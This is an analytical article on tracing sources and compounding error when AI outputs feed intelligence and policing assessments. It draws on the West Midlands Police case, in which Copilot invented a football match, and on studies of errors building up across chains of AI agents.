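# Tracing Sources and Compounding Error When AI Outputs Are Combined into One Assessment

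## How do AI outputs end up inside one assessment?

An aggregated assessment combines several inputs, such as reports, summaries, scores or forecasts, into one judgment for someone who has to make a decision. Intelligence agencies have produced such assessments for decades, and for most of that time people wrote nearly all of the inputs. AI models now translate, summarise, score or draft a growing share of them, and the final reader often cannot tell which ones.

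The reader of an assessment is badly placed to check it. *AI and expertise*, an essay that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to a service that can look where they cannot. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, for example, so a case officer recruits someone who can. The service now delegates to models in turn, which puts the decision-maker one step further from the original material. Provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what people or machines did to it on the way, connects the decision-maker to that material. Where the record is thin, an early mistake can look exactly like a fact by the time it reaches the decision-maker.

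### One assessment, step by step

Agencies usually describe their work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. These stages are useful for tracing a mistake because the people at each one mostly take the output of the previous stage as given. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* calls the cycle "an industrial-era artifact" and objects to treating AI as a way to speed up the same stages, which may be right as advice on how agencies should organise themselves.

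Suppose a government asks its analysts whether a certain foreign port will close within a month. The port is imaginary, but most of the uses of AI in this example are real, and officials or researchers have described them publicly.

Collection brings in far more satellite images of the anchorage, intercepted calls, local newspapers and shipping notices than anyone can go through, so software sorts the material first. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion piece, cites Project Maven, a US military programme that applies computer vision to imagery from operations. Video analysis that once took a great deal of manual work is increasingly automatic and continuous. Mistakes at this stage are usually omissions. If the software ranks a dull call about dredging repairs too low, nobody working at later stages knows that the call exists.

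The next step is translation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs a language programme that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages. According to the same piece in The Cipher Brief, this lets analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant fraction. In the port case, a harbour master's word for "restricted" might come out in English as "closed", and any colleague who does not know the language will work from the English.

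Extraction means pulling names, dates, places and quantities out of text or images and storing them as data. A model that reads "berth 3 closed on the 14th" and stores "port closed, 14th" has turned the closure of one berth into the closure of the port, and the original sentence is lost too unless somebody kept a link to it. Extraction also lets an organisation merge different kinds of material. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) studied how the US Department of the Air Force could fuse information from several intelligence domains to find and track targets. It concluded that datasets need the right metadata (data describing the data), and that analysts can anticipate a system's errors if they understand the limits of its training data.

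A person or an AI system then has to condense the collected material. The CIA's Osiris platform uses large language models to summarise publicly available material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. These models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. ExecutiveBiz, a trade outlet, reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris. Analysts in two agencies may therefore write separate papers on the port that both start from a summary by the same system.

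Scoring assigns a number, such as a relevance rating or the probability of an event. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined this step in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They saw the most promise in tracking indicators of conflict risk and in laying out possible outcomes immediately after a shock. In April 2025 they judged that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, but they expected the technology to change quickly, and it has. The two obstacles they identified seem likely to outlast that judgment. One is that these events are rare and the data on them patchy, and a stronger model does not by itself supply the missing records. The other is that some crises depend on one person's impulse.

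A model can also write the first draft from the collected material. An analyst then weighs the inputs and reaches a judgment. Official rules require the analyst to state how likely the closure is and, separately, how strong the evidence is. By this point, a single sentence about the port may have passed through five or six models.

### What the agencies have disclosed

At a public event on April 9, 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. In the coming years, the agency plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. They would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with the profession's standards of method, but Ellis said they would not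 do the analysts' thinking. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents.

The promise about thinking may be hard to keep. Key judgments are the few sentences at the top of an assessment, often the only ones busy people read. Whoever drafts them chooses the framing, and an editor who improves the wording will tend to keep that framing.

It is also unclear how much of that first report AI wrote. Government Executive's wording allows for some human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) rules it out, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". All of these accounts go back to Ellis, so someone who counted outlets would mistake paraphrases of one official's remark for several confirmations that no human was involved.

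If imagery counts, this was probably not the first intelligence report with no human involvement, though Semafor suggests it may have been. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, had already described products that the agency's systems make and send out with "no human hands". Breaking Defense reported that the agency puts a template around each of them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The label provides only a little provenance, since it shows that a machine made the product but not which images, model or earlier reports went into it.

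Adoption has sped up since the spring. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) describes a restructuring that CIA director John Ratcliffe announced in the summer. The restructuring turned the digital innovation office into a Directorate of Mission Systems and aims to make commercial technology easier to buy. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026) quotes Ratcliffe as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." In September, the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (2026).

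Rules for citing the results are less developed. Ellis has said that analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief lists the open questions, including how much confidence to assign to a machine-generated finding. It argues that agencies built their standards for sourcing and confidence around human workflows and have yet to redesign them.

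### The same structure outside intelligence

Other institutions build judgments in much the same way. Political scientists have long used quantitative models to estimate where instability or violence will break out, and Balakrishnan and colleagues point to the ViEWS competition, which tested models of conflict in Africa against one another. A humanitarian planner might consult several such forecasts, but the forecasts may well share a weakness. Conflict data has historically been unsystematic, and models that learn from the same incomplete records are likely to miss the same things.

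In policing, an invented football match ended up in a force's assessment. AI is also used in routine administration. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) puts the number of Pentagon workers using the department's GenAI.mil service at 1.5 million. A report to Congress is ordinary government paperwork, even when it comes from the military, and the legislators who read it depend on a chain of other people's summaries, as a president does.

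### Errors in series and errors in parallel

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) describes what happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials reviewed the underlying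 intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

Errors combine in series when one output feeds the next, as happened here. The chatbot's answer became the raw material for the report, and the report became the grounds for the operation. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the second use of AI introduced a new factual mistake. It supplied a familiar format, which apparently made the chatbot's answer look like a conventional intelligence product. Tracing the report back to its source helped in a way that further polishing would not have.

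The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) is a version of the story from the news agency AFP, and Schuler covered it for the shipping site gCaptain. Both articles credit CNN, but a hurried reader might still count three news organisations behind the story. All three articles depend on CNN's reporting, which is their common source, meaning one origin on which two or more seemingly separate inputs depend.

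Errors combine in parallel when an analyst counts outputs this way. The analyst treats agreement among several outputs as corroboration, the extra support a claim gains when a separate input points the same way. Corroboration is a sound idea, and people planning for AI rely on it. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend a suite of models whose outputs analysts would use as data points to "be compared and triangulated", and no single output would count as finished intelligence. They would have the models learn from different types and classifications of data. This should help make the outputs independent, though their stated reasons are practical ones such as cost and security.

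Independence needs a careful definition, because two good inputs ought to agree fairly often simply by both being right. The useful sense is this: once the true answer is fixed, the answer from one input gives no further clue to the answer from the other. For two inputs A and B, in the case where the port really will close,

P(A and B both yes | port closes) = P(A yes | port closes) × P(B yes | port closes)

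and the same must hold for the case where the port stays open. Correlated error is the ordinary way for this to fail. It is the tendency of inputs to be wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If two inputs are each wrong on one question in five, and independently so, both will be wrong on one question in twenty-five. If both lean on the same bad translation, the figure can rise as high as one in five.

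The inputs to an assessment can share a document, a translation, a model, or a tendency that several models learned from similar training data, so a check for independence has to cover all of these. Inputs from different models may therefore still be dependent. Two inputs from the same model can provide some corroboration if the model read unconnected documents, because it then had at least two pieces of evidence.

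In practice the two patterns occur together. In the harbour master example, one model mistranslates the word for "restricted" as "closed". A second summarises the English text, a third extracts a closure date from it, and a fourth uses that date in a forecast. The error passes through these steps in series, but the analyst receives the summary, the date and the forecast as three documents in different formats. Because they agree, they look like three independent sources, even though they all rely on the same mistranslated word.

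### The port example

Suppose the analysts put the chance that the port will close within the month at 50% before they see any inputs. They then receive six AI-produced inputs, and the answer in all six is yes.

Each input has the same reliability. It is yes in 80% of cases where the port closes and in 20% of cases where the port stays open, so its miss rate and false alarm rate are both 20%. These percentages describe how the inputs behave once the true answer is fixed, whereas the analysts want to know the probability that the port will close.

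The set-up doesn't specify how the six inputs are related. They might come from six models working on separate material, such as ship movements, a union's announcements and insurance prices, or they might all derive from the harbour master's notice. The individual error rates could be identical in both cases, and a decision-maker who saw only the answers would see the same six yeses.

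## What happened when an invented football match entered a police assessment?

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group a written assessment that mentioned a football match that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented the match. The group, which includes the police, the council and others, advises on the safety of large events, and was considering whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a game at Aston Villa on 6 November. It advised against letting them attend, and the game went ahead without them.

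Several inquiries then examined the assessment in detail, so the public record of its sources is unusually full. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave the most detailed account of its faults. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, sent his findings to the Home Secretary in a letter on 14 January, after his team had gathered about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews.

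### From a search to a written report

British police run large events with a gold commander for strategy, a silver commander for tactics and bronze commanders for particular jobs, such as intelligence. Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, described in a letter to MPs how the false match spread. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The match then appeared in the silver commander's plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager included it in a briefing to the first meeting of the gold group. Five weeks later it was in the report for the safety advisory group. The report stated that Maccabi had played West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

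The error passed along in series, as with the Chinese ship, and nothing in the report showed that the sentence came from Copilot. One interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for something false that an AI model presents as fact. Neither letter gives the wording of the query or the answer, so it's unclear whether Copilot made up the whole match or garbled a page about a real one.

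A list of old fixtures would have exposed the mistake. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match and won 1–0, according to the House of Commons transcript of 1 December 2025. He added that if Maccabi fans had really come to London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have had a report on how they behaved, and anyone assessing their behaviour should have wanted to read it. The force making the assessment never asked for one. Guildford replied that the item was irrelevant, which does not explain why the assessment included it.

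### Why the chief constable denied it

Guildford twice told the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, that AI was not involved. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" and answered "not at all" when an MP suggested an AI search. On 6 January he went further and said, "We do not use AI," according to the transcript in the committee's *Football Policing* (2026). He explained that an officer had found nothing in the national football system and had "basically googled" the question.

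There does seem to have been a Google search. In his later letter, Guildford said that the force's dedicated football officer had done it and that the intelligence manager had also used Copilot. He wrote that he learned about the use of Copilot on 9 January. It looks as though his staff had at first told him only about the Google search.

The MPs broadly accepted this. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that he had not misled them on purpose, citing evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had had five weeks since the first hearing to find out. The MPs called his failure to do so "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records that the Home Secretary told the Commons on 14 January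 that she did not have confidence in him. He has since retired.

In an update of 26 August, the police conduct watchdog said it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

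### Did the invented match cause the ban?

Some accounts imply that the invented match caused the fan ban. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that false information in a report drafted with Copilot led to the ban. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

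The written report containing the invented West Ham match came on 24 October, after the safety advisory group had already advised cutting the away fans' tickets to zero. The silver commander had briefed the group orally on 7 October, and Cooke found nothing materially wrong with that briefing, apart from a discrepancy about burning flags that a colleague introduced. Two days later the group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a partly inaccurate letter about the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. On 16 October the group heard a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the inaccuracies, and gave that advice. By the time the written report arrived, the advice had drawn heavy public criticism, and the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

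The group had already given its advice when it heard about the invented match. The police commanders had known of the match since September, and Cooke notes that the inaccuracies would have been in their minds when they decided what to recommend. But they kept planning to host the Maccabi fans for weeks after the intelligence manager's email. They changed course after a video call with Dutch police commanders on 1 October, which a review by the national football policing unit called the "tipping point". The invented match probably made no difference to the advice of 16 October. It could have mattered slightly on 24 October, when the group reconsidered the question and the ban stood. The IOPC wrote that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, which fits the reconsideration better than the original decision.

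AI may still have played a part in the decision. The Home Affairs Committee understood that some of the questionable information in the force's letter of 10 October, sent six days before the decision, came from an AI search. The committee had also seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query, but it did not identify those claims. A few weeks earlier, Cooke had attributed only the West Ham match to AI. The committee's findings indicate that AI contributed more than that, but not how much more. If AI influenced the decision, it probably did so through a plausible claim about Amsterdam that attracted much less attention than the match.

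The force also had real risks to consider. It expected large protests, and in early September it had received high-confidence intelligence that some local people were planning to arm themselves. The published evidence does not show whether the group would have made the same decision with an accurate account of Amsterdam.

### Eight inaccuracies and one direction

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. Seven concern Amsterdam.

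| Claim in the report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match; an interviewee attributed it to Copilot |
| The Dutch police response involved 5,000 officers | No evidence for the number; the force's own records had about 2,000, and Dutch police told inspectors 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
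| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group |
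| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven claims about Amsterdam make the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. If the errors were merely careless, some would probably have understated the trouble. Cooke's list is a selection, so this pattern isn't proof, but it fits his explanation of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that matches what one already expects. He thought this bias had affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly the force presented them. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

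The Home Affairs Committee agreed about the bias and added that the force had played down the threat that local people posed to the visiting fans. The committee thought the safety advisory group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for more afterwards, which gave the police a chance to "further harden" their case. Lord Mann thought the force had fitted the evidence to a solution it already wanted.

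Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took over as gold commander on 17 October, denied that officers had searched for material to justify a ban. He told MPs that the search that produced the West Ham match took place when the force still expected to host the fans. He is right about the timing, and the match is the only item on the list that doesn't make Maccabi's supporters look worse. His argument is much weaker for the other seven items, which appeared in a report the force wrote to explain the decision after it was made.

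The most likely common cause of those seven errors was an expectation shared by the people compiling the report. An AI search can reinforce such an expectation, because people have little reason to check an answer they already believe.

Cooke called his views preliminary and warned that they might change. He planned further interviews and fieldwork in six other forces. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026), a review of the force's controls dated 25 June, cites only his interim letter, so the final report may still have been pending that summer.

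### Where the trail broke, and what a citation rule would have caught

The most damaging gap, which had nothing to do with AI, was that nobody recorded the video call with the Dutch commanders. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, who took part for the force, made handwritten notes and briefed the silver commander the same day. He typed the notes into an email on 9 October, eight days after the call, and did not keep the originals. As a result, Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said or how Wilkinson had understood it.

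O'Hara told MPs that the call was kept informal and unrecorded to get a candid view. That was a reasonable aim, but the force then gave the call more weight than material that others could check. Lord Mann had visited Amsterdam and written a report on the disorder. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told the Home Affairs Committee that he had not fed the report into the risk assessment because first-hand information from the Dutch police had "superseded" the relevant part.

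Requiring a source for every claim would have helped only a little here. It would have shown readers that the claim came from an email written eight days after a conversation, which is a useful warning, but it could not have recovered what was said. The force needed a rule about keeping notes to preserve that. Joyce found that poor record keeping was a common root cause of weaknesses across the year's audits.

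Citations would have done more to prevent the merging of sources. For example, the report's figure of 5,000 officers looked like a count of officers in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris involving Israel's national team. Guildford told MPs that it was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the number needed over several days. A writer who had to cite a source for the number would have had to decide which of these it was.

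The figure of 500–600 fans may have a similar origin. Lord Mann thought that someone had added about 400 Israeli fans in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70 involved in street trouble. That makes about 470 at most, so it can't fully explain the figure. If he is even partly right, the report counted people as aggressors who were themselves at risk. Dutch police had gone to the casino because a group was waiting outside to ambush the fans.

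Merging the sources also made the report harder to check. When The Sunday Times took some of its details to the Dutch police, they did not recognise parts of it. This did not surprise Cooke, because only some of the material had come from them. The origin of the claim about people in the river is even less clear. On 1 December Guildford presented it as something the Dutch commanders had told his officer. The MPs later listed it among the questionable statements in the letter of 10 October, some of which came from an AI search. Without the notes or a label on whatever Copilot supplied, readers can't tell from the published record where the claim came from.

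A good citation gives a sceptical reader the chance to check the source and notice an exaggeration, but it does not prevent one. The force had assessed the official Dutch reports that describe a Maccabi supporter in a canal, and its own report still reversed the roles in the incident.

Some of the material had also bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. A citation rule would reveal this only if each item had to carry a reference from the intelligence system, so that a missing reference stood out. Even that system cannot be relied on to catch AI errors, because the intelligence manager was the person who ran the Copilot search.

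The West Ham match is the item a citation rule would most likely have stopped, provided the rule required the page behind the claim. "Open-source research" would have described the search accurately but would not have helped catch the error. A writer asked for a match report or a fixture list would have had to look for one, and none existed. With even the words "Microsoft Copilot, 5 September" beside the sentence, the safety advisory group would have known to be careful, and Guildford would have had the right answer for MPs on 1 December.

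Correct sourcing would not by itself have prevented the bias. The force could have sourced every sentence correctly and still written mostly about what Maccabi's fans might do, with little about the people who were threatening them.

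## How do errors grow as they pass from one model or report to the next?

Nobody removed the invented West Ham match between the first email and the written report. How often such errors reach a final report depends on how often each step adds mistakes and how often later steps remove them.

### Five steps at 95%

Suppose five models handle a piece of information one after another, and each does its own step correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all five do so is

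0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Each model looks reliable on its own, but nearly a quarter of such chains contain at least one mistake. With ten steps, the share of fully correct chains falls to 60%.

Checks at the handoffs help considerably. If they correct half of the new errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of getting through five steps without an uncorrected error is 0.975⁵, or about 88%. Ten steps with these checks are about as reliable as five without them.

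The calculation makes four assumptions, none of which is exactly true: every step has the same error rate, mistakes are equally likely on every subject, a single mistake spoils the result, and an error missed at the first handoff after it occurs stays in the chain permanently.

Mistakes tend to cluster on hard subjects, which makes the formula too pessimistic on average. Suppose the models never err on half of the subjects and err 10% of the time at each step on the other half. Average accuracy is still 95% per step, but the share of ten-step chains that are fully correct is now (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67%. On the hard subjects the share is only 35%, and a reader who knows only the average has no reason to distrust the chains on those subjects more than the rest.

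Many mistakes also leave the conclusion unchanged. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to model long tasks that AI agents divide among themselves. (An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search.) The paper acknowledges that the formula is too pessimistic when one wrong fact does little damage. In the port example, the mistranslated "closed" will change the forecast, but a wrong date for a routine inspection probably won't.

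Later steps can also repair an old error, or spoil something that was right. Let c be the share of claims that are correct before a step, r the share of wrong claims that the step repairs, and h the share of correct claims that it harms. After the step, the correct share is

c(1 − h) + (1 − c)r

If each step makes a fraction h of the correct claims wrong and repairs a fraction r of the wrong ones, the share of correct claims settles at r/(r + h) as the chain gets longer. Without any repair, that share shrinks towards zero. If each step harms 5% of correct claims and repairs 20% of wrong ones, the share levels off at 80%, so a first draft that is less than 80% correct improves as it passes along the chain.

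People can only fix an error if somebody can see it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that agents do unusually well at software because programs can test the output and mistakes surface quickly. They contrast this with long-range planning, where nobody can check a plan against a known answer and early errors compound at every later step. Forecasting whether a port will close next month is much more like planning than like writing software.

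### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides a good test of the arithmetic. The researchers had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitle files. They paired each edit with a second edit that reversed it. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the document before and after. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, 20 edits in all, with a fresh session for each edit.

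By the end, the three strongest models had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. The table compares some of the measured scores with what the series formula predicts from the first round trip alone.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Formula's prediction for 20 edits | Measured after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
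| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

The comparison is rough because the scores measure similarity to the original rather than the chance that a document is fully correct, but all five models did better than the formula predicts. Clustering probably explains part of this, since most of the models could edit Python code without loss but badly damaged many other kinds of document. Short tests also predicted performance over long chains poorly. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

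Many round trips did almost no damage, but a few caused losses of ten points or more each, and these accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly left it in place but introduced errors, which seems harder to spot because nothing is visibly missing.

Scores were lower for longer documents. For GPT 5.4, every extra 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. The formula could therefore give overly optimistic predictions for long documents if the model was measured on short ones.

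These models were current in the spring of 2026, and newer ones will probably do better. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the paper as a controlled evaluation of how well information is preserved. Real users might notice a damaged ledger long before the twentieth edit.

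### How a claim changes on the way

A later model may accept an invented detail as fact. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares this to a faulty spreadsheet formula that contaminates every chart built on it, and recommends asking at the handoff where a value came from. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied web searches in which one agent hands questions to others. The agent in charge may never be told that a search failed, or which pages support an answer. Telling the searching agents to report failures helped only a little. Passing on their full working would preserve the information, but would undo the main benefit of delegation, which is that the agent in charge has less to read.

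Caveats disappear quickly in summaries. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through a chain of 100 AI agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and was told to share the important parts with the next. Over 100 runs with Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, an average of about nine of the 26 tracked details survived. The city's name always did, but half of the quotations, percentages and hedged statements, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", were gone within one to three handoffs. A final agent that had to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing, because the details were no longer in the text it received.

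No real assessment passes through 100 models, and an instruction to share the important parts makes cuts more likely. But the caveats disappeared so early that a chain of five models would also lose many of them.

In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, the tentative versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones more cautious. Their spread on a ten-point scale of assertiveness shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. For a decision-maker, this may be as bad as exaggeration, because a rumour and a well-documented fact would be reported in the same moderately confident tone. Disagreement also faded, with a balanced text that gave three views on data privacy keeping fewer than one of them on average.

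Ghafouri and Ferrara did not track numerical ranges, but losing a range can hide a risk. Suppose a report puts the port's closure at 2 to 14 days, with every length equally likely, and the city has fuel for ten days. A summary gives only the midpoint, eight days. The next model compares eight with ten and reports that the fuel will last. Both steps look reasonable, but the result omits the one-in-three chance that the closure will outlast the fuel.

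Inferences can also end up reported as observations. An analyst sees three idle cranes in a satellite image and writes that loading has probably stopped. A summary says that loading has stopped, and the next one says that imagery shows it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) measured a closely related change in summaries of scientific abstracts. One abstract said that its findings had implications for government communicators, and the summary said that communicators "should consider" a particular style of writing. Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion (odds ratio 1.9, 95% CI 1.1 to 3.3). Summaries still need to be compared with the original, even when the model was told to be accurate.

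Translation adds its own distortions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that they built up as a small model repeatedly translated an English news article into Thai and back.

Finally, a search may retrieve an old AI output as if it were a source. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave agents outdated notes from earlier work, along with enough current evidence to solve every task. More capable models relied on the old notes less, but the harm was greatest for a mid-range model. Strong models seem to have coped by comparing the old notes with current ones, since outdated notes harmed every model when there was nothing current to compare them with. Giving the models a selected set of notes worked best, and giving them more time to reason did not solve the problem.

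In the port case, a search in November might return a summary from March that says the port is closed. If no newer document mentions the port, a better model may not help much, but a date and a source on the summary would help. Without them, analysts can end up building on their own earlier conclusions, as American analysts did with Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002.

### Where mistakes begin and who repairs them

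In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran 673 multiple-choice questions through chains of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now older models, and recorded each time a step corrected a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong.

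Planners' error rates ranged from under 1% (Gemini on programming questions) to 40% (GPT-4o on questions from standardised exams). Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence on the final result. The study's design favours that conclusion, because the planner answers the whole question and leaves the others few chances to introduce new errors.

Executors repaired between 1.3% and 10% of answers and critics between 2.7% and 5.2%, while harm ranged from 0.25% to 1.9%. These percentages seem to be shares of all answers, including the many that needed no repair, because they match whole-number counts out of all the exam questions (79 out of 789 for the best executor, Claude Sonnet 4). If so, Claude would have repaired about half of the roughly 160 mistakes made by the planners in its three chains, the same rate as in the arithmetic example. By the same calculation, GPT-4o as executor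 repaired fewer than one in ten of the wrong answers it received, most of which came from GPT-4o as planner. A check by a different model may be more useful than a check by the same one, although Claude was also better at these questions.

A chain can be more accurate than its first step. With GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the planner was wrong about 40% of the time and the final answer 9% of the time. Gemini alone did slightly better than the chain.

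Barrak also credits structured handoffs, in which each step passes on its answer in a fixed, validated format, with gains of up to 36 percentage points. The largest gain came on programming questions with Claude in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. But in the structured version, Claude's answers as planner were already about 96% correct before any handoff, so most of that gain probably came from the wording or format of the prompts.

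Multiple-choice questions make errors easy to trace. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined messier material, the records of 1,828 runs by agent teams on tasks such as web research, mathematics and programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the records for local mistakes that did not decide the outcome by themselves, and people checked a sample. It found such mistakes in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound.

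The agent that made a mistake was the one most likely to deal with it. It corrected 20% of these mistakes and worked around another 14%. A coordinating agent intervened in 10%, and fellow agents repaired only 1.4%. About 18% went forward unrepaired, and most of the rest were trivial, such as repeated actions. The true share of harmful errors that go unrepaired may well be higher, because the definition excludes any mistake that decided the outcome of a run.

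Huang and colleagues then replayed failed runs from the point of a mistake, once unchanged and once with a correction. In four of seven set-ups, the corrected replays succeeded more often than the unchanged ones, by 23 to 46 percentage points. The other three showed no clear benefit, and two of those involved gathering information from documents or the web, the closest match to intelligence work. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the corrections, and it is stronger than the models in many of the teams, so some of the improvement may reflect its ability and not just the removal of one mistake.

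Correcting the facts will not always help, because agents often reason badly from correct facts. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) traced the critical errors in two sets of agent tasks and found that most arose when an agent drew conclusions from information it already had. On one set, choosing wrongly between options accounted for 41% of the critical errors. In such cases, a citation would lead a reader to the right document, but the reader would still have to notice that the conclusion does not follow from it.

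### What the factor of 17.2 measures

People often repeat that independent AI agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator holds the factor to 4.4. These numbers come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). In the current version of the paper, both are "trace-level" factors. These factors are calculated from the text that agents produce during a run, and they estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong.

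For wrong answers, Kim and colleagues define a separate ratio, the failure rate of a team divided by that of a single agent, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply similar ratios. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0%, and teams with a coordinator 46.3%. The failure rate rose from 53% to 63% in independent teams, a factor of 1.2, and barely changed in coordinated ones. Readers could understandably mistake the 17.2 for a measure of wrong answers, since the paper's introduction also explains it as individual mistakes cascading through to the final output.

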